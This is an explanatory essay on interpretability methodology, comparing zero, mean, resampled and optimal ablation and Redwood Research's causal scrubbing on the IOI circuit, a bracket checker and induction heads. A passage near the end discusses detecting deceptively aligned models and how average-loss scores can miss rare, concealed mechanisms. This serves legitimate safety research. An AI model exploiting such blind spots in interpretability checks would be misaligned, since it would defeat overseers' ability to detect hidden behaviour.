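To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backup heads took over. A circuit without the backups could therefore have scored highly while leaving out part of what the model can do.

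To pass the team's completeness test, the circuit must have a logit difference similar to the full model's whichever set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so the team tried three ways of choosing them. The two logit differences stayed close when the team removed random sets or whole classes, such as all the name movers. The team then built sets one head at a time, each time adding the head that increased the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. (The recovery score is also 87 per cent, but this is a coincidence.) The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain what the circuit was missing.

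The researchers also tested a simpler 13-head circuit, without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, a recovery of about 97 per cent, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. On the recovery score alone, the smaller circuit looks better. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, whereas the larger circuit failed only when the heads to remove were chosen to make it fail.

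For the minimality test, the researchers took each head and looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make its contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, each with an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. This standard is lenient enough that one backup head passed because removing it lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 after all the name movers and negative heads were gone.

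### What each replacement value deletes

All these figures come from mean ablation, and another replacement value could change them. As an invented example, suppose a head outputs 11 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and 9 when it is the second. A later layer subtracts 10, then favours the first name if the result is positive and the second if it is negative.

| Replacement | Head's output | Result after subtracting 10 | Effect |
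|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | Strongly favours the second name in every sentence |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | Favours neither name |
| Resampled | 9 or 11 | −1 or 1 | Favours one name as strongly as usual, but the right one only half the time |

All three values remove the information about the current sentence. Zero also removes the constant 10, which the later layer relies on. Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation for this reason and because it gave noisy results.

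Replacing an activation with its mean keeps whatever is constant across the inputs averaged over, so the choice of inputs matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". In the task's own sentences the subject's name always appears twice, so an average over them would still have shown that a name was repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect. The average over the three-name sentences still indicates that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name, or whether one is repeated. The researchers also averaged within each template, so that a position always had the same grammatical role.

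Resampling differs from mean ablation even when both use the same set of sentences. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated layers, explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different activations. In the invented example, mean ablation produces a model with no preference, but resampling produces one that is confident on every sentence and right on only half of them.

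A resampled value also depends on the sentence that supplies it. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with the ones they produce on an altered sentence, while the rest of the model ran on the original. The table gives the results for an original sentence of the form "John and Mary … John".

| Sentence supplying the values | What changes about the subject | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
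|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Nothing | 3.55 |
| Tom and Anna … Tom | A new name in the same position | 2.45 |
| Mary and John … Mary | The other name in the same position | 1.77 |
| Mary and John … John | The same name in the other position | −0.99 |
| John and Mary … Mary | The other name in the other position | −3.16 |

Every row after the first shows the result of patching the same four heads, and the results range from losing less than a third of the margin to reversing it. The heads carry both the subject's name and its position, and position matters more. A researcher who used only sentences with the subject in the same place would miss most of what these heads contribute.

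Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patching experiment detects only components that carry information that differs between the two inputs. If "Joe Biden is the leader of" supplies the values for "Angela Merkel is the leader of", the experiment can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that represent the answer being a country, because that is true of both sentences. They prefer resampling for its precision. They recommend small changes between inputs when searching for a circuit, and changes that vary everything the circuit is supposed to compute when confirming a finished one.

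Another option is to add random noise to the model's input, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing words with other plausible words, because the altered text still resembles the model's usual input.

### Redwood Research's case against zeros and means

Wang and colleagues found the circuit at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. *Causal scrubbing*, also from Redwood, describes a method for testing explanations. Its appendix argues for using resampling to check the claim that a component doesn't matter, and makes three objections to zero and mean ablation.

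First, zero and mean ablation can both give a component a value it never normally has. For example, if its outputs fall into two clusters, the mean lies between them. Training did not shape how later layers respond to such a value, so the ablated model may do worse or better than it should. A resampled value is always one that the component outputs on some input.

This advantage has limits. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that the activations inside a model largely determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that never occurs in normal use. The Redwood researchers partly anticipated this, as they wanted replaced activations to keep some of their usual correlations but were unsure which ones mattered. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that even with resampling, the score can still favour the worse of two equally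 large circuits.

The second objection is that mean ablation affects measured performance unpredictably. In Redwood's example, a model predicts a number and happens to predict higher when one module outputs its mean, though that module is irrelevant to the data being studied. If the model usually guesses too high on that data, mean ablation makes the module look useful, but if it usually guesses too low, mean ablation improves the model and makes the module look harmful.

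*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) defends mean ablation against this kind of worry. It argues that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so a circuit is unlikely to score well because of them. It also reports that ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance, and that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching. The argument is reasonable on average, but a particular circuit can still benefit from the ablation, as the IOI circuit does on some sentences.

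Redwood's third objection is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the model depends on. Redwood gives the example of a hypothetical model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses M1 and M2. When dropout switches M2 off, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well.

Suppose M2's mean output is zero, so zeroing M2 is the same as replacing its output with the mean. The model responds as it did to dropout, by using M3 instead. Performance barely changes, so M2 appears not to matter, although the model uses it on every ordinary input. If a researcher resamples M2 instead, the model uses a normal-looking value from another input and performs significantly worse, which shows that it relies on M2.

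The backup heads in GPT-2 small resemble M3, and Wang and colleagues also suspected that dropout caused them. But resampling doesn't make such backups easy to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone and measured how well the ranking identified the backups, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The ranking scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means. A ranking that measured each head's effect conditionally on other ablations scored between 0.94 and 0.97, regardless of the replacement value. A head that is idle on ordinary inputs has little effect when ablated alone, so a better replacement value does little to expose it.

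### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson disagree with Redwood about what an ablation should measure. They ask how well the model could do without the information in a component, and they separate two ways in which a replacement can lower performance:

- **Deletion** removes information about the input that later layers need.
- **Spoofing** inserts misleading information, so the model treats the input as a different one, or responds in a way it never did in training.

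They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the classifier could do no better than give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The loss under resampling therefore includes the effect of adding wrong information as well as the effect of removing correct information.

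To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

best constant = the value *a* that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to *a*, intact model)

Here L measures how far apart the two models' predictions are, and the average is over the inputs for the task. Li and Janson call this method optimal ablation. In the invented example with outputs of 9 and 11, a value of 10 avoids favouring either name. If later layers respond linearly to the component and L is squared distance, the best constant is the mean. Language models are far from linear, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the kind of step-by-step adjustment used in training.

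The best constant gives a loss at least as low as any other replacement that ignores the current input. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower loss. A resampled value is a constant drawn at random, and the average loss over many constants can't be lower than the loss with the best one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task by ablating the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation, which substitutes the best constant, caused 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. None of these replacements carries information about the current sentence, so Li and Janson attribute all the damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

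The same holds for whole circuits. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation had an error 62 per cent lower than the best under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than the best under resampling. By this measure, small circuits can account for much more of the model's behaviour than they appeared to under earlier methods.

Li and Janson also compared Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit with circuits found by an algorithm. Under the older ablation methods, the algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 per cent less error than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less error. They count this in favour of their method, because people who had studied the model closely built the original circuit. But they are assuming that the hand-built circuit is roughly right, which is one of the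 things a faithfulness score is meant to test.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation has a weakness too, since a fitted constant might activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity, but GPT-2 small has eight backup name movers. Optimal ablation would also miss M2 in Redwood's example. Setting M2 to zero barely reduces performance, and the best constant can't reduce it more. Redwood is right that the model uses M2, even though it can perform almost as well without it. A researcher has to decide whether an explanation should include mechanisms that the model uses but doesn't need.

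Mueller and colleagues offer a version of optimal ablation in their benchmark, with two changes. They choose the constant that gives the lowest ordinary language-modelling loss, rather than the one that best matches the model's own predictions. They also fit each component's constant once, with the rest of the model intact, and reuse it in the search for circuits. This takes less computation, but the constants may no longer be the best ones when hundreds of components are ablated together.

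### The same circuit scored again

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed one part of the test at a time. In one variation, they ablated connections instead of whole heads. Ablating a connection changes what a single later component receives from a head, rather than what every later component receives from it.

| Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
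| Ablates whole heads | Ablate connections | Substantially higher |
| Uses means | Use values resampled from sentences with three unrelated names | Lower (statistically significant for heads but not for connections) |
| Ablates only token positions outside the circuit | Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Averages over about seven sentences per template | Average over more sentences | Higher, and rising with every increase |
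| Averages the logit differences, then divides | Divide for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

Scores also depended on the order of the names, and were consistently higher when the sentence named the subject first, as in "John and Mary … John", than when it named the indirect object first.

Some of the alternatives would have changed how much people trusted the circuit. Wang and colleagues describe it as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the fairest test ablates everything outside that set. Under that test, the median score was well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit outperformed the model it is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this is the test that best matches the hypothesis.

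The size of the averaging set is harder to justify as a deliberate choice. In a post about their study, Miller and colleagues say that averaging over about four sentences was enough to reproduce the published 87 per cent. They suspect that an average over so few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers, and that a larger set removes information about the names more cleanly. If so, part of the 13 per cent shortfall came from the averaging rather than from anything missing in the circuit.

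Scores also varied widely around the average. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

They found similar sensitivity in other circuits, including one in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it named the right sport about 33 per cent of the time, as random guessing would. When they resampled, using values from an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because those values always favoured a wrong answer. A circuit that was right a third of the time would therefore be no better than the baseline under mean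 ablation but clearly better under resampling. The Pythia circuit itself scored 0 per cent with resampling. This does not contradict the researchers who proposed it, because they were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything the task needs.

### A model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit for the IOI task, so we can't tell from these results which score is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Researchers know exactly what a model built this way computes and how.

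One Tracr model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. It works in two steps:

1. An MLP marks which characters are x.
2. An attention head averages these marks over the current position and all earlier ones.

The second step requires information about which positions come earlier. The head gets this from a direct connection to the input, which carries both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

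Suppose a researcher zeroes this connection. The head no longer receives the positions that determine which characters to include, so the output is wrong. By this test, the connection belongs to the circuit.

Suppose the researcher instead resamples the connection's value from another input, z, w, w, y, x. The character at the fourth position changes from x to y, but the position itself stays the same. The MLP still marks the x's in the original input, the head still averages over the right places, and the output is still 0.5, so by this test the connection is not part of the circuit.

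Mean ablation could give either result. An average taken separately at each position preserves the position, while an average over all positions erases it.

The difference had already affected a comparison of circuit-finding algorithms. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The algorithm tries removing connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output too much. They graded it on how well it ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect. With resampled values, ACDC scored 0.679 on the proportion model and 0.200 on another Tracr model, which reverses a sequence. With zeros, it scored 1.000 on both.

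The list of true connections that Conmy and colleagues used was itself based on zero ablation, so this result doesn't show that zeros are better for finding circuits. Miller and colleagues kept the resampled values and changed the list to the connections that resampling requires. ACDC and two other algorithms, which they had adapted to work on connections, then all recovered the circuits perfectly. The original scores were low because the algorithms used resampled values but were graded against a list based on zero ablation.

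### When the ablation defines the task, and when it is a mistake

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. The Tracr example supports this well, since working out positions is part of the task under zero ablation and part of the background under resampling, and neither choice is more correct. By the same reasoning, they recommend zero ablation of the IOI circuit for researchers who want to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation for those who want to know how the model picks the right name, given that it will output one.

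Miller and colleagues' advice about zeros is weaker than their general conclusion. In a comment on their post, a reader pointed out that averaging over ordinary web text would also remove the expectation of a name, and that "mean ablation" is undefined until the researcher specifies the text. One of the team conceded that the wording had been imprecise. A mean over web text also avoids zeros, which are arbitrary values in GPT-2 and can mislead later layers, as Li and Janson's results suggest. In a Tracr model, by contrast, the compiler gives each variable its own place in the activation, so a zero means only that the variable is absent. A fall in GPT-2's performance after zeroing therefore reflects both the loss of background information and damage from the zeros themselves.

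Many of the other choices can change the score without changing what the circuit has to compute. Averaging over four sentences instead of a hundred gives a noisier estimate of the same mean, and dividing before averaging gives a few sentences very large weight. Agreeing on a replacement value would solve only part of the problem, since Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that standardising it barely reduced disagreement between the resulting explanations.

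A finding can depend entirely on the replacement value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one range of inputs works better on that range than circuits found on other ranges. With resampled values, it had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. With means, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zeros it disappeared or, in two models, reversed. The paper concludes that the resampled activations had produced the apparent specialisation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value but uses it for its main experiments, then repeats them with means to check that the findings hold.

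A choice of ablation is clearly wrong when the test does not match the claim. For example, a score from ablating whole heads does not test a circuit described by its connections and positions. The choice is also wrong when the replacement value contains information that the ablation should remove. Li and Janson found a small example while computing means for the IOI task. The sentences have different lengths, so if only one sentence reaches the last position, the "mean" there is that sentence's own activation. They solved this by pooling the later positions.

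The ablation can also give the circuit the answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names, made by inserting a remark such as "Mary was happy" just before John gives away the drink. A circuit that discards repeated names should fail on these sentences, because it would discard both. They also tried sentences with a third "Mary".

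| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The full model did worse on the altered sentences, but the circuit still output the right name almost every time, about as often as before. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John", because the original researchers had found that other positions mattered little. The test therefore mean-ablates the paths from every other word, including the second "Mary". The circuit can detect only that "John" is repeated, so it always suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary".

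In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit the same head attends mainly to "John". The test was flawed because it used a list of positions made for a different kind of sentence. Using zeros or resampled values instead would have cut the same paths, so it would not have fixed the test. A score of 90 per cent on the original sentences could not have revealed the flaw, because "John" is the only repeated name in them.

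## A bracket checker tested by causal scrubbing: what an average hides

The circuit tests described so far ablate everything outside a circuit and let the circuit itself run normally. In *Causal scrubbing*, published in December 2022, Redwood Research proposed a stricter test that also replaces activations inside the proposed mechanism, wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. The team resampled activations throughout because it objected to replacing them with zeros or means. It tried the method on a small transformer that checks brackets and on a small language model.

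### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

Suppose a model reads three numbers and answers true or false. A researcher believes that part A of the model determines whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D answers "true" if either of them is. The researcher also believes that the third number and a further part, C, don't matter. Causal scrubbing tests this hypothesis in five steps:

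1. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is an intermediate result, such as "the first number is greater than 3", and the arrows show which results depend on which.
2. The researcher matches each node to a part of the model. Parts without a match count as unimportant.
3. A program picks a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. For each matched part, it randomly picks another input that gives the same result at that node. Part A may take its activation from (8, 0, 4), for example, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
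4. For the unmatched parts, the program picks any input at all.
5. The program runs the model with all these activations in place and compares the output with the right answer for the reference input. It repeats this many times and averages the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed model (the model with all the swaps in place) should have the same loss as the intact one. The swaps are nested, because the program computes each replacement activation from earlier activations it has also swapped. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and is therefore harder to satisfy. The most detailed hypothesis about the bracket checker combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

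The Redwood team converts the scrubbed loss into a percentage of loss recovered with the usual formula, but uses a different baseline, the random-label loss. To get it, they leave the model intact and score each of its answers against the right answer for another, randomly chosen input. They chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses. Someone with no idea why could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and scrubbing that hypothesis gives exactly the random-label loss. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and recommends it only for comparing hypotheses.

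### The bracket checker's scores

The bracket checker has three layers with two attention heads each. It reads up to 40 round brackets and classifies the sequence as balanced, like "(())()", or unbalanced, like "())(". The team tested it on random sequences, of which 26 per cent were balanced. The intact model classified 99.99 per cent of the sequences correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

One way to check whether brackets balance is to read from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. The sequence is balanced if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. The Redwood researchers believed that the model does something similar, with two "count" heads checking the final total and one "depth" head checking that the total never falls below zero.

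| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count heads check the total, depth head checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The second hypothesis, plus where the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The second hypothesis, plus where the depth head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
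| The second hypothesis, plus both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Inputs and outputs unrelated (random labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The scores were useful for comparing hypotheses. The second hypothesis improved on the first because the researchers had noticed that the count heads react to sequences that start with a closing bracket. Later scores fell, as one would expect if the more detailed claims were partly wrong, and the team concluded that its account was subtly incorrect in several ways.

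The scores are harder to interpret on their own. One of the more detailed hypotheses, that the count heads rely on a first-layer head that computes the share of opening brackets, scored 88 per cent. As a control, the team gave the count heads that first-layer head's activation from a random sequence, which should have removed the information they supposedly need. The score was still 84 per cent, so all the evidence for this part of the mechanism is the difference of four percentage points.

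The average also does not show where the errors fall. An early hypothesis about the depth head's input scored 77 per cent, but the scrubbed model's loss on balanced sequences was 3.61, the same as if it had given the right answer a probability of just under 3 per cent every time. The score stayed high because three-quarters of the sequences were unbalanced and the scrubbed model was heavily skewed towards answering "unbalanced".

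### 72 per cent recovered, but worse than a constant guess

In a comment after publication, a member of the team pointed out that the final hypothesis did worse than a constant guess. Always giving a 26 per cent chance of "balanced", whatever the brackets, results in a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed model's 1.22. The comment first gives the final score as 80 per cent and later as 72 per cent. The second figure matches the published losses, since (4.30 − 1.22) / 4.30 is 0.716.

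The constant guess explains nothing, but on the same scale it would score 87 per cent, higher than every hypothesis that includes a claim about the depth head's input.

The random-label baseline causes this. A model with shuffled labels, like a zeroed model, is confident even when it is wrong. It gives the wrong answer about 39 per cent of the time, and each mistake adds about 11 nats to the loss, which means the model gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.) A person who knew nothing about a sequence would hedge and have a much lower loss.

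The Redwood researcher still considered the result meaningful. Scrubbing preserves the original model's confidence, so even a scrubbed model that is usually right incurs a large loss on each mistake. The researcher expected that rescaling its outputs to a sensible level of confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess, but did not report trying this. Tao Lin, who had written the team's software, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

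The accuracy figures partly support the researcher. Always answering "unbalanced" is right 74 per cent of the time, and the scrubbed model was right 82 per cent, so the hypothesis captures something. But if 74 per cent accuracy counted as zero and perfect accuracy as 100, the final hypothesis would recover only about 31 per cent.

### Induction heads: 35 per cent, then 86

The team's other test concerned induction heads in a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. For example, the model reads "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If "Durs" appears later in the text, the head attends to the token that followed the first "urs" and predicts "ley".

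In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head compares these marks with the current token, and copies the token it finds. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests three claims that follow from this:

- The information about what to look for comes only from the current token. Scrubbed alone, this claim recovered 51 per cent.
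- The information used for matching comes only from the previous-token head. This recovered 79 per cent.
- The information to be copied comes only from the token itself. This recovered 90 per cent.

Together, the three claims recovered 35 per cent. The researchers then revised the account. They allowed the other first-layer heads to contribute in a fixed way, which raised the score to 62 per cent, and let the induction heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, which raised it to 76. Running some first-layer heads without any scrubbing gave 91 per cent, but left those heads unexplained. The final version replaced the unscrubbed heads with a simple rule for how three of them behave, and scored 86 per cent. (The post's introduction gives 89, but its final experiment and the main post both give 86.)

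These percentages have a different baseline from the bracket checker's. The researchers gave the induction heads activations from another text and left the rest of the model alone, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scale therefore covers only 0.053 nats. The standard account left the loss at about 0.194, and its faults were visible because the scale was so narrow. Against a baseline of 4.0, it would have scored 99 per cent.

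In a comment a few months later, a *Causal scrubbing* co-author wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers. They would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 per cent. At lower scores, they could not tell whether the explanation was mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful.

### False hypotheses that recover everything

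A high score is harder to trust because false hypotheses can also get one. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post from 2023, examines this problem with small programs whose workings are known exactly. Causal scrubbing did well on a program that adds four digits in a particular order. Among 24 hypotheses about the order, the correct one had a scrubbed loss of zero, and the loss grew with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

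Other false hypotheses passed. In one example, the task is to output 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match (the XOR function). The model does this badly, outputting only the first bit. The false hypothesis is that the model outputs the second bit, so scrubbing keeps the second bit and picks the first at random.

| Input | Right answer | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
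|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the model worse on two inputs and better on the other two, and the changes cancel. The post counts this as 100 per cent recovered because the average error is unchanged. Under Redwood's formula the score is undefined, because random labels also give an average error of 0.5, which makes the denominator zero.

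The post's second example avoids that problem. The inputs are lists of digits whose last entry is always +1 or −1. The right answer is the sum of the list, but the model adds 2 to it, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last entry. Scrubbing therefore resamples that entry, with four equally likely results:

| Last entry in the reference list | Last entry the model reads | Error |
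|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |

The average error is still 2. Random labels give an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100 per cent, of the performance.

Cancellation can occur only if the intact model makes errors, as both of these models do. If a model's loss is already zero on every input, scrubbing can't improve it on any of them, so nothing can offset the damage scrubbing does. The post therefore advises caution with models that perform badly on the task. The bracket checker's loss is almost zero, so it avoids this problem. Cancellation is a greater risk with language models, because even the best ones have a substantial loss on ordinary text.

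A false hypothesis can even make the scrubbed model outperform the original. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which the model guesses the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. In easy rounds, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can always answer "I don't know" for 0 points. Its best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which gains 0.25 points on average.

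The false hypothesis is that the model knows the correct answer in hard rounds. For each hard round, scrubbing may therefore substitute any round in which the model supposedly gives that same answer. Half of these are easy rounds in which its guess happens to match the required bit. The scrubbed model therefore answers half the hard rounds correctly and never gets one wrong. Its average rises to about 2.6 points, more than ten times the original's, because the swaps are chosen using the correct answers.

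The bracket experiments had a milder form of this problem. In one of them, the team split the depth head's input into several terms and took them from different sequences. The score rose from 77 to 84 per cent, although permitting more swaps should have lowered it. Some inputs carried a misleading signal that the sequence was unbalanced, and mixing terms from several inputs weakened that signal. The team did not accept the improvement as genuine.

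### Quicksort, mergesort and the level of detail

The hypotheses in the cancellation examples predict the wrong outputs. A hypothesis can also predict the right outputs but suggest the wrong steps. For example, quicksort and mergesort both sort a list, but quicksort divides the list around a chosen element, while mergesort sorts smaller lists and combines them. If a researcher's graph has a single node for "the sorted list", scrubbing can't distinguish them, because they always produce the same result.

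A researcher who expects a model to use quicksort might take a perfect score as confirmation. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns against this, and adds that procedures which agree on every test input can behave very differently on other inputs. A reader pointed out in a comment that causal scrubbing can distinguish quicksort from mergesort if the researcher draws quicksort's intermediate steps as separate nodes in the graph, because scrubbing a model that uses mergesort would then damage its performance. A score therefore supports an explanation only down to the level of detail in the graph.

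### Testing a prediction of the hypothesis

One of the developers of causal scrubbing replied to the post that the method is best understood as computing a prediction. If the hypothesis is true, making all the permitted swaps won't change the model's average performance. A change in the average therefore counts against the hypothesis, but the average can also stay the same when the hypothesis is false, so the test can't prove it true. The developer regretted having presented the method as a test of hypotheses in general.

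This reply is a fair answer to the counterexamples, but accepting it means losing most of what a reader would want from a high score. If passing is weak evidence, its strength depends on how likely a false hypothesis was to fail. The developers had already proposed making failure more likely by letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis, which rules out some of the swaps. If a small addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the bracket case, an adversary could require all the terms to come from the same sequence, which would lower the score from 84 per cent back to 77.

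An adversary who can only forbid swaps would not catch the model that adds 2. As long as the program draws replacements at random from a group of equivalent inputs, a change from +1 to −1 is as likely as the reverse, so the average error remains 2. A reader suggested a harsher version, in which the adversary chooses the worst replacement and uses it for the whole group. If every list receives a last entry of +1, half the errors are 2 and half are 4, so the average rises to 3 and the score falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

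The Redwood team had no complete procedure of this kind. They did not know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model into incompatible parts, and they suspected that no efficient check could reject every false explanation.

### Rare behaviour

An average can also hide a rare failure, even when no errors cancel out. Suppose a stand-in matches a language model perfectly on 9,999 tokens out of 10,000, but its loss on the remaining token is 10 nats higher. It gives the right token a probability about 22,000 times lower than the model does, so it completely misses the model's behaviour there. Yet the average loss rises by only 10 / 10,000, or 0.001 nats. If the baseline loss is 10 nats above the intact model's, the stand-in scores 1 − 0.001 / 10, or 99.99 per cent.

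A score of 99.9 per cent allows ten such tokens in every 10,000. If the behaviour never occurs in the test text, the score doesn't change.

In *Causal scrubbing*, the Redwood team hoped that researchers could detect deceptively aligned models, which behave well under testing while pursuing other aims. Researchers would compare explanations of why a trusted model and an untrusted one take similar actions, and a difference between the explanations could reveal deception. But researchers explaining average loss on ordinary text have little reason to include a mechanism that rarely affects that loss.

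Commenters on the *Practical Pitfalls* post disagreed about whether an explanation needs to include such mechanisms. One defended the average, arguing that researchers often want to explain a single fact, such as why a model does well on a test set, to predict whether it will do well elsewhere. A model's outputs also contain random interference between features, and explaining that noise would not help them predict this.

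Another commenter replied that a mechanism with no net effect on the test set may be decisive on other inputs. A rule that rarely helps in testing might be essential later, and leftover memorisation that looks like harmless noise might ruin the model's performance. This second argument is stronger for rare or concealed behaviour, because researchers can safely ignore noise only if they know it is noise, and they can't learn that from the average.

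Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood researchers, later drew a more pessimistic conclusion in a review of the project. He still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. But he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that interpretability research would not be able to produce one. He recommended judging techniques that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks.

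### Scoring each example

The simplest remedy for cancellation is to compare losses before averaging. In the XOR example, scrubbing changes the average error on every input by 0.5, and in the example with the added 2, it changes the error by 2 in half the runs. An average of the absolute changes would reveal both. *Practical Pitfalls* reports that the Redwood researchers had started to look at individual samples too.

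Even a comparison of losses can miss a change, because two different outputs may be equally far from the right answer. Several commenters proposed comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's, for example by their KL divergence. One gave the example of a model that has learned sin(x) and is tested on data where the right answer is always 0. A scrubbed model that outputs cos(x) instead has the same average squared error over a full cycle, so it would recover 100 per cent of the loss. Comparing the two curves directly would show the difference.

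A developer of the method replied that matching outputs doesn't guarantee a complete explanation either. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with a single sin(x) reproduces every output but leaves out two of the three components. Comparing outputs input by input avoids the problem with averaging, but it covers only the inputs the researcher tried, and a completeness test is still necessary.

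### Guaranteed bounds

A mathematical proof can cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation of a model into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some number. The proof assumes that any unexplained part of the model does whatever would hurt accuracy most, so a false explanation gives a bound that is low but still true.

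They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Average accuracy was 0.9992. The head attends much more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one) and copies the number it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the pattern:

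| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 0.9531 |
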